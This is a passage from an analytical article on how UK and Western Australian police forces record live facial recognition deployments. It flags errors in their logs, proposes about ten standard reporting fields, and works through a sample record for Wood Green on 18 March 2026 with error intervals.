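| Watchlist size | every row | every row | every deployment | no |
| Age of photographs | no | no | no | no |
| Number of cameras | no | every row | no | no |
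| Faces | every row, as an estimate | every row | every deployment | total |
| Incorrect alerts | every row | every row | every deployment | total |
| Confirmed and unconfirmed alerts shown separately | yes | partly, through interventions | partly, through interventions | no |
| Sensitivity in the force's own streets | no | no | in a linked report | no |
| Results by demographic group | no | no | in linked reports | no |

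London's log is the best of the four, but it contains errors that a spreadsheet formula would have caught. In Uxbridge on 1 October there was one false alert among 12,308 faces, or 0.008%, but the force gave the rate as 0.00008%. Three rows have dates out of sequence, one by a year.

Holyhead's 18 rows cover 10,264 faces and two alerts, both recorded as correct. Two rows for 25 February 2026 show no alerts, but each records one intervention and one arrest or other disposal. Either the alerts are missing from the table or officers acted for some other reason. The page's last update is also dated 9 January, weeks before those deployments.

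Essex reports no false alerts, which could mean that every alert was correct or that some errors went undetected. The 16 deployments on its page had 145 alerts, all marked positive, but only 118 positive interventions. Someone apparently judged the other 27 by comparing pictures. If all 27 were wrong, precision would be 81%. That is very unlikely, but a reader can't rule it out as easily as in London, where the force confirmed all but about 2% of its alerts in person. Essex also lists exactly 1,000 faces for one deployment, which looks like a guess, and "9.469" for another, which software would read as fewer than ten faces.

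### Ten fields and the disputes behind them

A record needs about ten fields for an analyst to compare two deployments. Each field would have prevented or shortened a past dispute.

A report should first give the software's name and version. With these, readers would have seen that Essex relied on a test of software it didn't use, and when London's algorithm changed. The report should also give the threshold as a number instead of a word such as "conservative".

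The record should give the number of people and images on the watchlist, and the age and type of the photographs. Press reports of the size of the Western Australian list differ by a factor of two. The number of images matters as well as the number of people because each extra photograph is another chance of a false match. An entry such as "median age four years, 6% not custody photographs" would have drawn attention to the side-on picture of a missing child that produced a false alert in Essex.

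The number of faces is probably the least reliable field. Essex's totals conflict, as already described. In London, 30 of the 47 deployments in January and February 2026 have a face count that is an exact multiple of 15, where chance would give about three. The pattern disappears from March. The force labels the column an estimate, so staff may have counted a sample and multiplied it by 15, then changed the method.

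Something else may have changed later in the year. These are all the deployments on the high road in Wood Green, north London:

| Date in 2026 | Duration | Faces | Faces per hour | Alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January | 5h 56m | 21,660 | 3,700 | 14 |
| 18 March | 5h 15m | 31,360 | 6,000 | 22 |
| 22 May | 6h 20m | 31,385 | 5,000 | 19 |
| 24 July | 4h 10m | 8,743 | 2,100 | 15 |
| 16 September | 4h 46m | 4,324 | 900 | 15 |

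Faces counted per hour fell by 85% between March and September, while alerts per hour fell by only about a quarter. A drop in foot traffic is unlikely to explain the difference, because it should have reduced alerts by a similar proportion. Perhaps the cameras covered less of the pavement, or the software stopped counting the same person repeatedly. Croydon's counts stayed high, so the change wasn't the same everywhere. The September deployment had London's highest rate of alerts per face this year, but much of that may be due to the lower face count. A note on how staff counted faces would show whether it is.

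A report should break down alerts by verdict, including a category for alerts that nobody resolved, and state who reached each verdict and how. Without that, the precision of the early London trials can be calculated as anything from 19% to 67%. London's four categories already provide most of this. Readers shouldn't use the outcomes of stops as a substitute for verdicts. Garbett (2026), in *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London*, reports that police took no further action against 925 people they stopped after alerts in 2025. Most of those matches will have been correct, since many people are on the watchlist only so that officers can check on them.

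A seeded test is the only field in a report that fills the empty cell in the two-by-two table. Its record should give the numbers of people, walks and alerts, the age of the test photographs and the instructions to the walkers. If the two Essex tests had been reported with these details side by side, readers could have seen at once that one group had been told to keep their heads up. The report should also record the conditions on the day: the number and position of cameras, light, weather, crowding and recognition time. Holyhead's column for the number of cameras covers one of these.

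Counts by demographic group are only useful if the report also gives the number of people from each group who encountered the system. We can't tell whether chance explains the share of Black people among London's false alerts, because nobody recorded who walked past. Garbett found that 145 of the 231 deployments in 2025 were in wards with a smaller share of white residents than the London average. That is suggestive, but the people on a high street aren't the same as the people who live around it. An observer's count of a sample of passers-by would be crude but still better than using the census.

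The last field is an interval for each rate. Sussex's "100 percent" would have read "100%, and at least 95% in the long run".

### The record for Wood Green, 18 March 2026

This deployment is a good test of the form because two of its 22 alerts were false, the most in any London deployment this year. The entries come from the force's log unless the table gives another source.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
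| Software and version | NEC; version unpublished |
| Threshold | 0.64 |
| Watchlist | 17,338; number of images and age of photographs unpublished |
| Faces | 31,360 (estimate); method of counting unpublished |
| Alerts by verdict | 19 correct and confirmed, 1 correct and unconfirmed, 2 false and confirmed, 0 false and unconfirmed |
| Who judged them | officers in person for 21; unpublished for 1 |
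| Seeded test | none published; 79% at this threshold in the laboratory's test |
| Conditions | high street, 5h 15m; cameras, light and weather unpublished |
| Groups | unpublished |
| Intervals (calculated here) | false alerts per million faces: 64 (8 to 230); share of alerts that were false: 9.1% (1.1% to 29.2%) |

The rate of 64 per million is 17 times London's average for the year. At the average rate, a deployment of this size would have two or more false alerts about 0.6% of the time. But the log covers nearly 300 deployments, so there was about an even chance that at least one would have a result like this. The interval is therefore the most useful entry in the table. If the laboratory's sensitivity held in Wood Green, about 25 people on the list walked past and the system missed five of them.

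About half of the form is empty. The force must have known the missing entries on the day, except for the seeded test and the group counts.

### Cost, gaming and secrecy

Seeding needs few staff, though forces can fairly object that it takes them away from other work. With 231 deployments a year, two different people walking past the cameras at each one would give London 462 walks, enough to estimate the system's sensitivity to within three or four percentage points. London couldn't easily argue that this takes too much staff time, because the force doesn't record the officer hours behind each deployment, as the Mayor told Garbett.

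The weak record of medical checklists is a better reason for doubt. If making the STARD checklist compulsory added only about two items to the average paper, a code of practice might do no better. But a log, unlike a paper, is a table, so software can block the publication of any row that has a blank field or categories that don't add up.

Forces may also try to improve a published number instead of the system. The College warns them against concentrating on the true recognition rate, because a force can raise it by lowering the threshold until officers can't cope with the false alerts. Raising the threshold is more tempting in public, because it reduces false alerts and nobody counts the extra misses. Publishing the true recognition rate and the false alert rate together makes either tactic visible. A force could also improve its seeded test results by using recent photographs and cooperative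 staff, so the record has to describe both.

Filling the watchlist with people who are easy to find would raise precision, but the effect is tiny at London's current error rates. At the Notting Hill Carnival in August, police used the cameras to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven of them, according to the Home Office. The log lists 221 alerts there, one of them false. Leaving out those 86 people would lower precision only from 99.5% to 99.3%. The effect could be much larger for a force with more false alerts.

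Western Australia hasn't explained why it withholds its threshold. If the worry is that wanted people would exploit it, the other three records are evidence against that, since they all include their thresholds. Knowing that the threshold is 0.64 doesn't tell someone how their own face will score. But a table showing that sensitivity drops to 30% for people in a certain kind of hat would help anyone avoiding arrest, so a force might reasonably give detailed results on disguises only to the new oversight body.

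Even with complete records, the deployments would still have covered different crowds. Wood Green had 22 alerts on 18 March, while Richmond, in prosperous south-west London, had two on 16 October. Under STARD, medical researchers should report how severe the disease was in the patients who had it and which other illnesses the rest had, but police can't do the equivalent for people who walk past unidentified.

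Medical laboratories deal with a similar difficulty by having an outside body send them all the same samples and compare the results. British police forces could do the same by having 200 volunteers walk past the vans in London, Essex and Sussex, using the same photographs of them each time. Any difference in sensitivity would then come from the software, the settings or the street. The test still wouldn't show how many wanted people in each place keep their heads down as they pass.
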